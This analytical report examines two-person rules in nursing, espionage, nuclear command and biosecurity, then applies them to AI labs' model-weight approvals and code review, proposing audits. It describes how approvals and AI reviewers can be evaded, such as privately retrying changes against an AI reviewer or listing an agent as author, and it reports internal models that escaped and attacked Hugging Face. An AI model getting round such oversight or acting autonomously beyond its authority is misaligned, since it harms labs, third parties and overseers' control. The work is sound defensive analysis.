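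Reviews of the research offer less support for double-checking. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, Koyama and colleagues concluded in a review that double-checking, as nurses practice it, does not effectively reduce errors in giving medicines. The study of antimicrobial doses cites what seems to be the same review but states the conclusion more cautiously, saying there is insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. The cautious version is easier to defend, because most of the comparisons did not define or measure the independence of the two checks.

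The two checks are often not independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which nurses confirm the details together. In a primed check, one nurse might ask "that's five milligrams, isn't it?", which leads the other to look for five. The review lists the main barriers to double-checking as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Two signatures on a form therefore don't prove that both people checked.

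In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot planted errors and avoid hazards, participants typically carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check but handled six of the eight errors and hazards correctly. They seem to have caught most of what they did through their own care rather than the formal procedure.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check were not clearly worse than those that checked every drug, so the survey doesn't clearly favor checking everything. Because the units reported their own errors, the pattern may partly reflect which ones were more willing to admit mistakes.

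These figures don't apply directly to a vault. Nurses don't try to give the wrong dose, so the studies measure how well a partner catches honest mistakes and miss any deterrent effect. Even an inattentive partner may deter a thief, who can't be sure the partner will stay inattentive. But nurses see real errors from time to time, while a custodian may go a whole career without seeing a theft. It's hard to stay alert for something so rare, so custodians may well be worse than nurses at noticing a problem.

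### How often known spies had partners

Espionage records suggest that a two-person rule would have seriously hindered most spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research center, covers 209 Americans who have committed espionage-related offenses since 1947. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 60 percent volunteered and 40 percent were recruited. Family or friends recruited 40 percent of those recruits, or about 11 of the 67 (16 percent).

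This is only an indirect guide to how many spies acted alone, because volunteers may find partners later, as Walker did. But a relative who recruits a spy rarely has access to the same safe, so the share of spies with an accomplice who could have served as the second person under a two-person rule was probably well under 16 percent.

Most spies also kept going long enough to give a partner several chances to notice. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) found that among those who had begun since 1990, 41 percent spied for one to five years, 19 percent spied for longer, and 40 percent were caught within a year. A two-person rule would not have covered everyone, since 37 percent of this group had no security clearance. Some of them stole secrets or relied on other people's access, and others passed on sensitive but unclassified material.

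The database includes only people whom the authorities detected and, in most cases, prosecuted, which could bias the share of conspirators in either direction. Lone spies may be harder to catch, and so underrepresented, because they have no accomplice who could confess. But two custodians who share a safe can hide each other's thefts, so the most dangerous kind of partnership may be the least likely to appear in the database.

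### The absence of an unauthorized launch

No one is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority. This is the most important evidence for nuclear safeguards, but it is weaker than it first seems. If unauthorized launches happened at random about once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 60 years. Given this record, frequent unauthorized launches are very unlikely, but we can't rule out a rate that would be intolerable for such a weapon.

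It is also hard to tell how much credit the second person deserves, because screening, locks, codes and votes from other crews all protected the same weapons. The years before 1977 are the best test of the Minuteman crews, because no outside code restrained them. But we can't tell from those years how many officers ever wanted to launch, and if none did, any rule would have had a perfect record.

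One dramatic story of a second officer preventing a launch comes from the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, American forces near Cuba were hunting the submarine, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". In Orlov's account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky calmed down, consulted the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov and the deputy political officer Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

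Orlov describes a consultation, not a veto, although popular versions often credit Arkhipov alone with saving the world. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, calls Orlov's depiction of the order to assemble the torpedo "controversial". At a 1997 conference, Arkhipov placed the danger at a different moment, after an American plane fired near the surfaced submarine. He said Savitsky might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them. According to the Archive, Arkhipov avoided discussing the possible use of the nuclear weapon or his own role.

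Other officers confirm parts of the story. Peace News, a peace-movement publication, compares Orlov's account with those of Leonenko and Mikhailov. All three agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind. Peace News adds that Savitsky needed the consent of the two other senior officers to fire, and that Arkhipov probably helped change his mind. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya that Savitsky believed war had begun. But Ketov was not aboard B-59, so his account is secondhand.

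The safest conclusion is that Savitsky seriously considered using the torpedo and talked to other officers before deciding against it. This supports requiring a second person's agreement, because it forces an angry or frightened commander to explain the decision aloud. It doesn't show that he would have fired if he had been alone.

B-59 is also unusual because someone reported what happened. When a second person prevents a breach or a mistake, there is usually no record of it, so the documented cases exaggerate how often two-person rules fail. A better test would compare similar posts with and without a two-person rule. The US Navy could attempt this, since its Top Secret keys normally require two people and its Secret keys do not, although spies presumably try harder to get the Top Secret keys.

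### Two people in the laboratory

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected at least 17 others, raised arguments both for and against requiring a second person. Bunn and Sagan write that the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. His main motive seems to have been to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, so a screening program that looked for sympathy with terrorists would have missed him. A two-person rule has the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess a colleague's motive.

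In The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?*, Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist and longtime critic of laboratory security, said that with video surveillance and a two-person rule in 2001, "in all likelihood the anthrax mailings would not have occurred". He may be right, since preparing the spores must have taken more than one session, and a partner would have had several chances to notice. But the partner would have seen an anthrax specialist working with anthrax, and would have had to know what Ivins was supposed to be doing that day to recognize a crime. A culture can also be regrown from a tiny sample, so counting vials would not necessarily reveal a theft, just as the Navy's inventories did not reveal copied keys.

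A second person also creates more problems in a laboratory than at a safe. Microbiologists often work at different times because their cultures grow on different schedules. Sending a colleague into a high-containment room only to watch doubles the hours people spend near dangerous organisms. The observer can also distract the person handling them or make that person hurry. The rule could therefore increase the chance of an accidental infection while reducing the chance of a deliberate release, which is probably much rarer. Cameras avoid the extra exposure, but a recording helps only if someone who understands the work looks at it.

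The National Research Council accepted that laboratories holding dangerous pathogens and toxins deserve special security, but concluded that a culture of trust and responsibility was the most effective protection, according to ScienceBlog's *Securing biological select agents and toxins*. An opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that nearly everyone writing about such research had since ignored either the threat from insiders or the view that closely monitoring scientists' mental health could have prevented the anthrax mailings.

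An advantage of the Council's approach is that colleagues notice changes in one another over months that a camera or an assigned observer may miss. Its weakness is that people often don't report what they notice, as happened with Mobley's coworkers. A two-person rule has the same weakness, because the partner also has to be willing to report a friend. But the rule does at least make one particular person responsible for noticing, who can't assume that somebody else will speak up.

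## Which controls at AI labs need two people today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that an employee needs a second person's approval to access model weights, and both describe a similar rule for some code changes. Neither company seems to have published an outside test of its rule comparable to the 2016 audit of the NSA's data centers. The companies also acknowledge exceptions, and AI systems now do part of the code review.

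### How a request for weights works

Anthropic's rule belongs to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that the company adopted in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. It acted as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), access to the weights takes four steps:

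1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, which a thief who has only a password would lack.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes the request when the employee makes it.
4. The system opens access for a limited period, then withdraws it automatically.

Anthropic presented this as a practice that other security-conscious organizations already followed. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) had described a similar system a year earlier. OpenAI's AccessManager service sends each access request to the approvers listed in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that holds weights requires "multi-party approval", though OpenAI did not specify how many people that means. Each grant expires unless someone renews it.

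In both systems, the second person approves the access but not what the employee does with it. Until the grant expires, the employee can work alone, as if a Navy custodian had helped open the safe and then left the room. The design therefore works better against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account than against a dishonest employee who gives a plausible reason for access. Anthropic mainly describes the first benefit, that a single compromised account is less likely to expose the weights.

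Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which gives other people time to notice a theft. If, for illustration, a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours. The thief at the CIA needed little more than an hour. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult.

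### Who can reach the weights without asking

A computer cannot run a model without loading its weights. In 2024, OpenAI said that models have to be online to be useful and that this exposes them to attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. People cannot approve every machine's use of the weights, so the two-person rule covers only some of the ways to reach them.

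| Route to the weights | Does a second person approve? |
|---|---|
| Employee requests temporary access | Yes, each time |
| Person or service uses standing access | Not each time |
| Server runs or trains the model | Not each time |
| New code runs on such a server | Only if someone else reviews the code |

Standing access means that an account keeps working without a new request. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a security campaign begun in April had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems where it keeps weights or customer data. That seems to conflict with the 2025 description, in which any employee who needed the weights had to get authorization when they needed them. The accounts may have opened the systems but not the weights files, or they may have reached only customer data. They may also have been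 exceptions, since Anthropic said in 2025 that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The 2026 paper gives no count of the accounts before or after the campaign.

OpenAI's position is similar. In 2024 it wrote that research sometimes made exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate. In August 2026 it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had cut standing privileges in its research environment, again without giving numbers.

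### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including the company's own employees, but a footnote limits the insider protection to "basic" insiders, defined as people with neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. The standard does not commit to stopping "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone who has persistent access or can request temporary access.

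Everyone who could use the two-party approval therefore falls outside the standard. "Sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on a person's access, not on skill or foreign backing. By that definition, Whitworth would have been a sophisticated insider on the Niagara Falls, although his method, photographing cards, took little skill.

The second approval still hinders these people, and Anthropic says it is working on stronger protection for higher security levels. But it does not claim that its present controls would stop them, and it does not publish how many there are. The number could be large if "systems that process model weights" includes most of the machines its engineers work on. Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

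Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the danger a model poses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's goals under the new version, promises protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3 but reserves the right to change the specific tools. This commits Anthropic to a level of rigor but not specifically to requiring a second approver. The company also says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

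One of the roadmap's goals does bear on insiders. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for worrying behavior by employees and other AI systems. These records might catch someone who misuses approved access, which the approval step cannot do. The public roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic also plans to extend the two-person rule.

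### What OpenAI required for Astra

OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 because of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its highest risk category for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" without describing them. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

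The fuller account, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), covers possible misuse by customers and the model acting beyond its authority. It does not mention a second approver for access to weights. The omission probably reflects the post's subject rather than a change of policy, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval, along with encryption, logging and continuous monitoring, as a protection for weights. The framework gives multi-party approval only as an example of an access control, so it does not commit OpenAI to requiring a second approver every time.

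Under OpenAI's new rule for alarms, if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a useful default because the activity is supposed to stop even if the people on call can't decide. On a Minuteman missile, by contrast, a lone launch vote could take effect if no other crew blocked it in time.

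### What outsiders have checked

The usual yardstick for weight security is a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report, it identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five security levels. The report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. RAND warned that if AI systems improved rapidly, adequate security would require immediate investment.

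A second approver is a serious obstacle to a criminal with one stolen account, but a state may be able to compromise two employees. ASL-3 excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, including those that work through insiders, so it does not cover the top of RAND's range of attackers.

Regulation now gives OpenAI a legal reason to describe its weight security accurately. Its framework also serves as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and as the framework that a California law on frontier AI requires. OpenAI initially checks its own compliance, and it promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to draw up a plan if it finds that it has not followed the European code.

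Both companies cite SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. These cover a company's information security in general, and the certificates alone don't show how often someone reached the weights with one approval or none. Anthropic also had outsiders audit its initial ASL-3 design and said they made important suggestions, but it did not publish them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more access. It saw nonpublic evidence and received answers to more than two dozen questions for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but that review concerned the automation of AI research.

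A lapse in a different safeguard suggests why outside checks matter. In May 2025 Anthropic described filters that block help with biological weapons as central to its new protections. The filters then failed to cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this itself, but during those months a reader of its published policy would have had no way to know.

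### Linwei Ding's badge

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, involved documents rather than model weights. According to the Justice Department, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a later indictment contained seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Wire China counts more than 1,200 documents, totaling over 14,000 pages and containing 105 alleged trade secrets.

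Ding apparently needed nobody's approval to copy files he could already read. He resigned on 26 December 2023, and three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese company. Google searched his network activity and discovered the uploads only after that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). The last upload was about seven months old. Google had the evidence in its records but, as at the NSA and the CIA, nobody acted on it in time.

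Google also checked its surveillance footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his American office while he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so he would seem to be at work, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague may have known nothing of the theft and thought of scanning the badge as a favor, as the guards at Orly presumably did when they let Johnson take their shifts.

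Ding's case suggests a weakness in any rule that relies on door records. A badge reader logs a card, so a person carrying a friend's badge could register as two people. The camera recorded who was there, but Google had no reason to look until it suspected Ding. This was not a case of two people defeating a two-person rule, because the badge hid Ding's absence and played no known part in the copying.

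Reviewing every change to Google's code would not have stopped him either, because copying a document changes no code.

### Who reviews the code?

Code review matters for the security of model weights because a program on a server that holds them could copy them without any employee making a request. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Automated tests run, another person reads and approves the change, and the developer merges it. Automated systems then build and deploy the new version.

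OpenAI said in 2024 that merging infrastructure code for deployment required multi-party approval, and that it restricted who could start the systems that build the code. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, makes particular teams responsible for critical files, and asks for extra reviews of some changes. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that humans review code before it enters the shared codebases. These contain some of its research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code it uses directly for model development or infrastructure, so the review rule may not cover the rest.

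The harder problem may be the amount of code to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed one company's push to raise its developers' output with AI. AI came to write about 90 percent of the pull requests, and the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each roughly doubled. The company kept up by using AI review and automatic approval to bypass its human reviewers.

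The share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed, but merge rate is a poor measure of quality. A reviewer who reads every change and approves nine in ten produces the same merge rate as one who approves nine in ten at a glance. In making a similar point, He and colleagues put more trust in reverts, the changes that undo an earlier change. By April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests per developer to 1.8 times, so the share that were reverts fell by about a fifth. If looser review had let in much more broken code, that share should have risen.

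This is fair evidence about ordinary mistakes at one company but almost none about sabotage. Developers revert a change when they notice something is wrong, and a change that secretly copied data would be written to work normally. Similarly, the Navy's inventories balanced while Walker was photographing its keys, because the originals were still there.

AI developers leave many code changes without formal review by a second person, at least in the code that researchers can see. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted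 contributors, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in a constant set of repositories. The companies may well apply stricter rules to the private code that handles model weights.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) studied GitHub projects that already used AI agents. In the projects that merged some changes without review, 69 percent of the agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. For human authors, the figure was between 8 and 14 percent for every type of change. The projects seem to have saved their reviewers for riskier work, so skipping review isn't always careless. But tests catch later mistakes, and Anthropic uses automated tests to check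 that new infrastructure code doesn't break its security rules, so a bad change to a test can be riskier than it seems.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code got approved faster than those from core members.

### Does an AI reviewer count as the second person?

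An AI reviewer isn't a person, so it can't satisfy NIST's definition of two-person control, but it might still do the second person's job of noticing a wrong act. Anthropic has used its model Claude to help review routine code changes since at least 2025. By early 2026 a Claude model was also checking proposed changes for obvious security flaws and for differences between what they were supposed to do and what they did. Anthropic described this as an addition to human review, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied let automatic approval replace some human review.

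Unlike a person, a software reviewer does not get tired after a hundred reviews in a day or go easy on friends. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs certain commands. Anthropic found that this check was weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly every request was harmless. Most users had set the tool to approve code changes automatically. In August 2026 Anthropic also said that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors about faulty training tasks.

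Tests of AI reviewers have had mixed results. A Claude model that watches Anthropic's coding agents caught 91 percent of 187 staged attacks, but the attackers were AI agents, not employees who knew the system. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that pull requests by humans merged slightly faster if GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them, while pull requests by bots had a merge rate about 21 percent lower with Copilot review than without it. Copilot's review evidently did not make it easier for bots to get code merged, but merge rates can't show whether it would have caught a deliberate flaw.

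The main objection to using an AI as the second reviewer is that it may not be independent. If one company's models both write and review its code, a shared blind spot could let a flaw past both (a common-cause failure). A dishonest developer might also be able to test a change privately against the AI reviewer until it passed, whereas repeated attempts on a colleague would arouse suspicion. Anyone who can edit the reviewer's instructions also controls its decision. OpenAI's "auto-review", which approves or denies actions by its agents, has a related weakness, because a poor configuration can let an agent bypass it. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to do so in tests, but those tests are not evidence about what a determined employee might do.

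Two-person review also depends on whom the software records as the author. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to write a change and then approves it. If the system lists the agent as author, the engineer counts as an independent human reviewer even though only one person took part, as happens when an administrator approves his own request through a shared account. To prevent this, a company would have to treat the person who directed the agent as the author and require approval from someone else. An AI review is a useful addition to that person's approval, but a poor replacement for it when the code can reach the weights.

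## What do these cases predict for AI labs?

These cases suggest how an AI lab's two-person rule is likely to weaken and where an auditor could find the weakness before a thief does, but they can't show whether a lab will lose its model weights. The predictions apply to labs that require a second approval for weight access, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. Each prediction describes something an auditor could look for, and would be wrong if the auditor didn't find it.

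Public promises alone give an auditor little to test. One developer had promised controls that would make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published policies, scored it zero on whether it had set numerical thresholds for keeping its models contained.

### Copies that leave no gap

A lab will probably be able to prove that it still has its weights, but not that nobody has copied them. When Walker photographed the Navy's keys, its inventories still balanced, and copying a weights file also leaves the original untouched. Labs do have an advantage, because a computer can record every time someone reads a file and a safe can't.

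An auditor could pick 100 reads of the weights at random and try to match each one to an approved request or a listed account. If the prediction holds, some reads will match neither. These are more likely to involve secondary copies, such as the snapshots a lab saves during training or a version it lends to a customer, than the main storage. Stray copies are a real danger. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, starts from two leaks, one of Meta's LLaMA model and one of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

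Stolen weights also stay useful for longer than stolen cipher keys. The Navy changed its keys daily, so the KGB needed Whitworth to keep stealing new ones. Weights lose value only as better models appear, so a thief at a lab needs just one unwatched session.

### Administrators and borrowed logins

Some people at a lab will be able to both use and change the approval system. Schulte had that power at the CIA and used it to restore a right that his managers had withdrawn. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar advantage held by Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia. He could search the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. They also cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

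Labs almost certainly share this condition, because somebody has to maintain the approval software, and the engineers who do so may also work on models. An auditor would compare the list of people who can request access with the list of those who can edit the approval rules, then check who approved each past edit. A few names on both lists would be unsurprising, but edits that nobody else approved would be more serious.

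Access also tends to outlast a person's need for it. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 percent of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute, a demotion or a transfer. The CIA first tried to remove Schulte's wider administrator rights 18 days after moving him to another branch. An auditor could use a lab's personnel records to measure the same delay for every engineer who changed teams or resigned.

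Shared passwords are a weaker prediction for AI labs. The CIA's developers kept theirs on a wiki page, but Anthropic requires each employee to log in with a physical security key, which is harder to share. Outsiders can still take over an account. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, reports that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and used them to reach internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says that the repository does not contain its model weights, and that it has since acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

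The more likely weak points are accounts that belong to programs, because several engineers may be able to use the same one. An AI agent working under an employee's login creates the same problem, because its requests will appear in the log as the employee's. An auditor should look for two approvals from the same machine and for any approval from a program's account.

### Settings, deadlines and habits

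SAC installed a lock on its missiles but left the crews' part of the code set to zero. A lab could similarly undermine an approval system that works perfectly by configuring it badly. It might make nearly every employee an approver, let one approval grant access to the weights for a year, or approve requests automatically if nobody answers within ten minutes.

People usually have a respectable reason for this kind of setting. According to Bunn and Sagan, guards at some nuclear sites in the United States and Russia patrolled without ammunition, apparently because shift managers wanted to avoid an accidental shooting. In a lab, the reason would probably be that an urgent job can stop overnight while every approver is asleep. Companies have no close counterpart to SAC's fear that a lock might prevent retaliation, so this prediction deserves less confidence than most of the others. But an auditor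 can easily test it by checking the live settings and their change history instead of the written policy.

Evidence that labs bend rules under a deadline is stronger. At Malmstrom in 1962, airmen got around an unfinished launch system because SAC wanted missiles on alert immediately. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

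The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. The dispute was about how tests were monitored, so it isn't direct evidence about weight access. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made the broader claim that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that failed its new security requirements, so rivalry doesn't determine every decision. If deadlines weaken the approval rule, an auditor will find emergency bypasses clustered before releases and some waivers with no end date.

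The cases most strongly predict that approval at AI labs will become a formality, as the missile checks did at Minot. Bunn and Sagan describe an even clearer case at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. A new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards seem to have tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. Guards inside heard the hammering but assumed it was construction work.

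Someone who approves access to model weights is in much the same position, because nearly every request is honest. After a few hundred requests, an approver has learned that reading the reason doesn't change the decision. An auditor would expect to find very few refusals, very few questions to the requester, and many approvals made within seconds.

### Repairs that stay unfinished

Defense One reported that in 2019, six years after Snowden, the NSA had still not properly implemented its two-person rule, and inspectors later repeated the finding. AI labs are younger but show signs of the same pattern. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists multi-party authorization among the security requirements that Anthropic had described in 2023. In 2026 the company was still cutting the number of accounts with standing access. That isn't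 proof of neglect, since the company and its systems grew a great deal in the meantime, but the NSA gave a similar explanation when it cited daily changes in its work.

OpenAI has made its security repairs in bursts. In August 2026, according to NDTV, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, and the company later announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Bursts like these can fix a lot quickly, but in the NSA's similar campaign of 40 measures, officials marked measures complete without having counted what they were supposed to reduce. A lab that repeats this mistake will have no figure from before the work began to compare its results against, and the same findings will return in later audits.

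In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving into the third, which is meant to protect against criminal gangs and insiders. He stressed that no public information supports the estimate. If he was right, most leading labs were only beginning to protect themselves against their own staff.

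### How losses come to light

If a lab loses its weights, it will probably learn about it late and from somebody else. The table gives the time from the first known theft or error to its discovery.

| Loss | Time to discovery | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Walker ring's cipher keys | 17 years | Walker's former wife told the FBI |
| Courier vault at Orly | About 2 years | Johnson deserted, and his wife and his accomplice confessed |
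| TRW's cipher cards | About 2 years | Arrests in 1977; Boyce said his co-workers never suspected him |
| Embassy secrets from Moscow | About a year | Lonetree turned himself in |
| Six warheads from Minot | 36 hours | Ground crew at Barksdale carried out the required check |
| Snowden's NSA documents | About 10 months | Snowden's disclosures appeared in public |
| CIA hacking tools | Almost 11 months | WikiLeaks began publishing them |
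| Google's AI documents | About 19 months | Google learned that Ding was running a Chinese company, then searched its logs |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | Days | Hugging Face announced the attack |

Only the Minot warheads were found through a routine check in the organization that had lost track of them. The people who made that check worked at another base and had no part in the original mistake. The median for the seven thefts of secrets is 19 months.

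The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved no human thief, but as in earlier cases, the warning came from outside. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. Independent researchers also told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found ways to see OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports.

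In a recent counterexample, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of planting it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job", which was a fair claim in this case. A useful measure for an auditor is the share of a year's security incidents that an outsider reported before the lab noticed them.

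The long delays also make the absence of known thefts less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. With a typical delay of 19 months, a theft in the second half of 2024 could easily have been unknown at that date. A thief who used the model quietly instead of publishing it might never be found out. The CIA's task force thought the same about the agency's own files.

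This gives labs a reason to keep their access logs for years. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because its records went back far enough. A lab that deleted its logs after 90 days could not investigate any of the seven thefts in the table.

### A lab with 200 approvers

Suppose a lab has 200 people who can approve access to its weights and receives 12,000 requests a year. I invented these numbers because no lab seems to publish them.

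| Measure | Result over a year | What an auditor would check next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 24, or 2 per thousand | Whether approvers refuse requests that are plainly wrong |
| Time to approve | Half within 10 seconds | How long it takes to open and read a request |
| Emergency bypasses | 24, of which 15 fell in the 8 weeks before releases | Who reviewed each one afterwards |
| Accounts that skip approval | 60 | Which of them a person can log into |
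| People with both roles | 170 can request as well as approve, and 6 of those can edit the approval rules | Who approved the changes those 6 made |

The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether approvers are careful. A lab could refuse two requests per thousand because its staff rarely make bad requests or because its approvers rarely refuse them. The auditor can find out which by planting 30 bad requests among the real ones, such as one from an engineer who cites a project he left months ago. If approvers refuse all 30, they probably miss fewer than one bad request in ten, because approvers who missed one in ten would catch all 30 only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If they refuse only 12, the approval is close to a formality.

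People being tested should not know that a test is coming. For years the contractor that guarded Y-12 earned top scores in mock attacks and $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators then found that its managers had told security officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Some participants said the defenders had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear so that hits on them would not register.

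The approval times in the example look bad because ten seconds is hardly enough to compare the stated reason with what the requester is working on. The bypasses look worse. Eight weeks are about 15 percent of a year, so if deadlines had no effect, about four of the 24 bypasses should have fallen in those weeks.

Sixty accounts that skip approval may be less alarming than they sound, because the servers that run a model have to load its weights constantly. Those accounts could make 99 percent of all reads in a healthy lab. The auditor would set aside the accounts that only machines can use and ask the owner of each remaining one why it still exists.

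The number of possible approvers matters as much as anything in the table. If a requester can choose among 200 approvers, and one in ten never reads the reason for a request, a thief needs to know of only one of those 20 careless colleagues. The lab could instead have software pick an approver at random from people who know the project. Each request would then have about a one in ten chance of reaching a careless approver, and each refusal would leave a record.

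A lab this size also doesn't need 200 approvers. At five minutes each, 12,000 requests a year take 1,000 hours. Twenty people could handle them in about an hour a week each, and that is enough people to cover time zones and holidays. Cutting the list would follow RAND's 2024 report on weight security, which prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

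Certificates and interviews don't provide any of these figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors who verify developers' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". To verify a two-person rule, they would need the raw logs, the live settings and permission to plant requests.

### Where labs differ from military units

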